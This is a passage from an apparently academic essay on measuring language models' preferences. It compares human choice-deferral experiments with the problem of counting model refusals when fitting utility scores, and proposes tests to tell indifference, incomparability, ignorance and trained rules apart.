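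Willingness to pay to avoid a choice was taken as evidence of incomplete preferences in the earlier experiment, but later researchers interpreted it differently. In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), participants could let a random device choose between a lottery with known chances and a bet with unknown ones. Half of them did so more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these repeated users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl consider those who would never pay consistent with Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, and think those who always would may simply like randomising.

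In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested whether forcing people to choose makes them inconsistent. Students at the University of St Andrews saw 26 selections from a set of five headsets. Some had to pick a headset from every selection, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from a randomly drawn selection. Winners who had deferred on that selection chose at the end and paid a fee of £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once.

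Of the students who had to choose, 57% made no inconsistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference was statistically significant only when Costa-Gomes and colleagues combined the two experiments. These figures leave out people who deferred even when only one headset was on offer and a few whose choices looked random. When the researchers included these participants, the difference was slightly larger, at 56% against 72% (*Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”*, 2022).

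People who choose less often also have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test by luck. That share was practically zero for the forced group and about 10% for the group that could defer. The corrected scores were 57% and 61%, respectively, so most of the difference disappeared. Better evidence of a difference comes from people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. Of these, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer, while decisive people did about equally well in both conditions. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, showed no overall difference.

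A theory by Georgios Gerasimou explains much of the deferral by proposing that a person chooses an option if she prefers it to everything else on offer, and otherwise defers. One participant chose headset V when offered V, W and Y, and headset Z when offered Z, W and Y, but deferred whenever V and Z were both available. Her choices do not contradict each other. They show that she preferred both V and Z to W and Y, and suggest that she could not rank V against Z. The theory described behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did for 81% of the people who deferred, although it fitted only 30% of them perfectly.

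These results suggest that some inconsistency in language models' forced choices may come from gaps in their preferences. They also suggest checking whether any improvement in consistency from permitting neutral answers is due only to the model choosing less often, since fewer choices will produce fewer contradictions. However, a student who deferred risked losing money, while a model that answers "it depends" loses nothing, so its neutral answers are weaker evidence that it has difficulty choosing.

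### What happens to refusals in the statistics

A utility function needs a number for every option, so researchers have to decide what to do with non-answers before they fit one. Suppose they ask a model which building a town should have and put each question 100 times:

| Question | Chose the first | Chose the second | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or pool | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Temple or pool | 19 | 1 | 80 |
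| Temple or library | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the researchers drop the refusals, they find that the AI model chose the library over the pool 80% of the time and the temple over the pool 95% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model with the pool's score set at 0, the library scores ln(80/20), or 1.39, and the temple scores ln(95/5), or 2.94, so the temple ranks first. These scores also predict that the AI model would choose the temple over the library 83% of the time, although it refused all 100 times it was asked to choose between them.

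If the researchers instead count each refusal as half a choice for each option, the temple beats the pool by 59 to 41 and ties with the library at 50 to 50. The best-fitting scores are then 0.98 for the library, 0.68 for the temple and 0 for the pool, which supposedly means that the model prefers the library to the temple 57% of the time. This reverses the earlier ranking of the library and the temple, even though the model's answers are the same.

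Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers, while Khan and colleagues gave "no preference" a score of 0.5, which is equivalent to splitting the answer evenly between the two options. Splitting is reasonable for an answer of "equal", but it is harder to justify for a refusal, which does not imply that the options are equal.

Dropping refusals is reasonable only if the model would have answered the refused questions much as it answered the others. This would be true if a trained rule caused refusals at random. But if the model overrides the rule only when it strongly favours one option, the 20 answers about the temple and the pool would come from unusually clear cases, and 95% would overstate how often it favours the temple. The model gave no answers about the temple and the library, so we cannot infer how it would have compared them from any assumption about the other refusals.

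Researchers can report a range instead of choosing one way to count refusals. If every refusal is counted as a choice of the pool, the temple wins 19 times out of 100, and if every refusal is counted as a choice of the temple, it wins 99 times. The range for the temple against the library is 0 to 100. The only firm result is that the model favours the library over the pool. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) show that incomplete preferences similarly yield an interval instead of a single number when measuring people's well-being, and that any method of turning the intervals into a complete ranking has to settle the incomparable cases by a value judgement. Someone who ranks the temple above or below the library is likewise adding their own judgement to the model's choices.

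### Telling the four readings apart

A non-answer may reflect indifference, incomparability, ignorance or a trained rule, and each explanation implies a different response when researchers change the question. They can improve one option, supply missing facts, penalize not choosing, or ask a question of the same form about a subject no developer would worry about, such as which of two villages should get a new bench. The harmless question has to be as hard as the original, with options as closely matched and facts as scarce.

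| Reason for not choosing | One option improves slightly | Missing facts arrive | Not choosing has a small cost | Equally hard question on a harmless subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Chooses the improved option | Usually chooses, if facts were missing | Picks either option to avoid the cost | Still answers "equal" |
| Incomparability | May still not choose | Still does not choose | May accept the cost | Still does not choose |
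| Ignorance | May still not choose | Usually chooses | May accept the cost, especially if it can choose later | Does not choose until it has the facts |
| Trained rule | Does not choose | Does not choose | Does not choose, unless the rule gives way | Chooses, if it has a preference |

Penalizing a model for not choosing by taking away points assumes that it wants points. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's design suggests applying the penalty to the outcomes themselves. If the model does not choose between two charities, for example, a coin flip could decide which one receives the money, and the donation could be 1% smaller. A model that wants either charity to have more money then has a reason to choose, but its answer would count as a revealed preference only if the donation were real.

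The evidence covers only parts of the table. Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas are a rough test of added information, but they also change the question from a general priority to an action. Khan and colleagues' cover letters are a rough test of a less sensitive subject, but the options were not equally close. Ajayi and colleagues improved outcomes step by step, but their models had to choose every time, so the results do not show whether a small improvement would end a refusal. In both *Mind the Gap* and *Randomness, Not Representation*, the model lost nothing by giving a neutral answer.

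Incomparability and a trained rule are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the model may go on declining after a small improvement to one option and after it has all the facts. A very large improvement helps to distinguish them. A model that cannot rank a library against a temple should still prefer ten libraries to one small shrine, whereas a rule against comparing religious buildings with others would apply to that choice too. The harmless question about villages provides a second check, but a model trained to be cautious about everything might decline to answer it as well, and so look like a model with gaps in all its preferences.

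A model that follows a rule can also make the same choices as an indifferent one. If developers have trained it to say that all lives are equally valuable, it will answer "equal" when the numbers are the same and choose the larger number when they differ. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to look at what the model does when nobody asks it to compare lives, such as whether it puts equal effort into writing appeals for flood victims in two countries. A consistent difference would be evidence against indifference, but equal effort would not establish indifference, because Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote equally well whatever the prize.

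A rule and a value may sometimes be the same thing. A doctor who refuses to rank patients by nationality may have learned the rule at medical school and now believe that such rankings are wrong, so her refusal expresses what she values. A language model's refusal could also express a value if the model kept to the rule in unfamiliar situations and gave up something else it preferred in order to do so. If it abandons the rule as soon as the prompt asks for a single letter, as GPT-4o may have done on the four-point scale, the rule is more like an office policy that the estate agent drops when a client insists.
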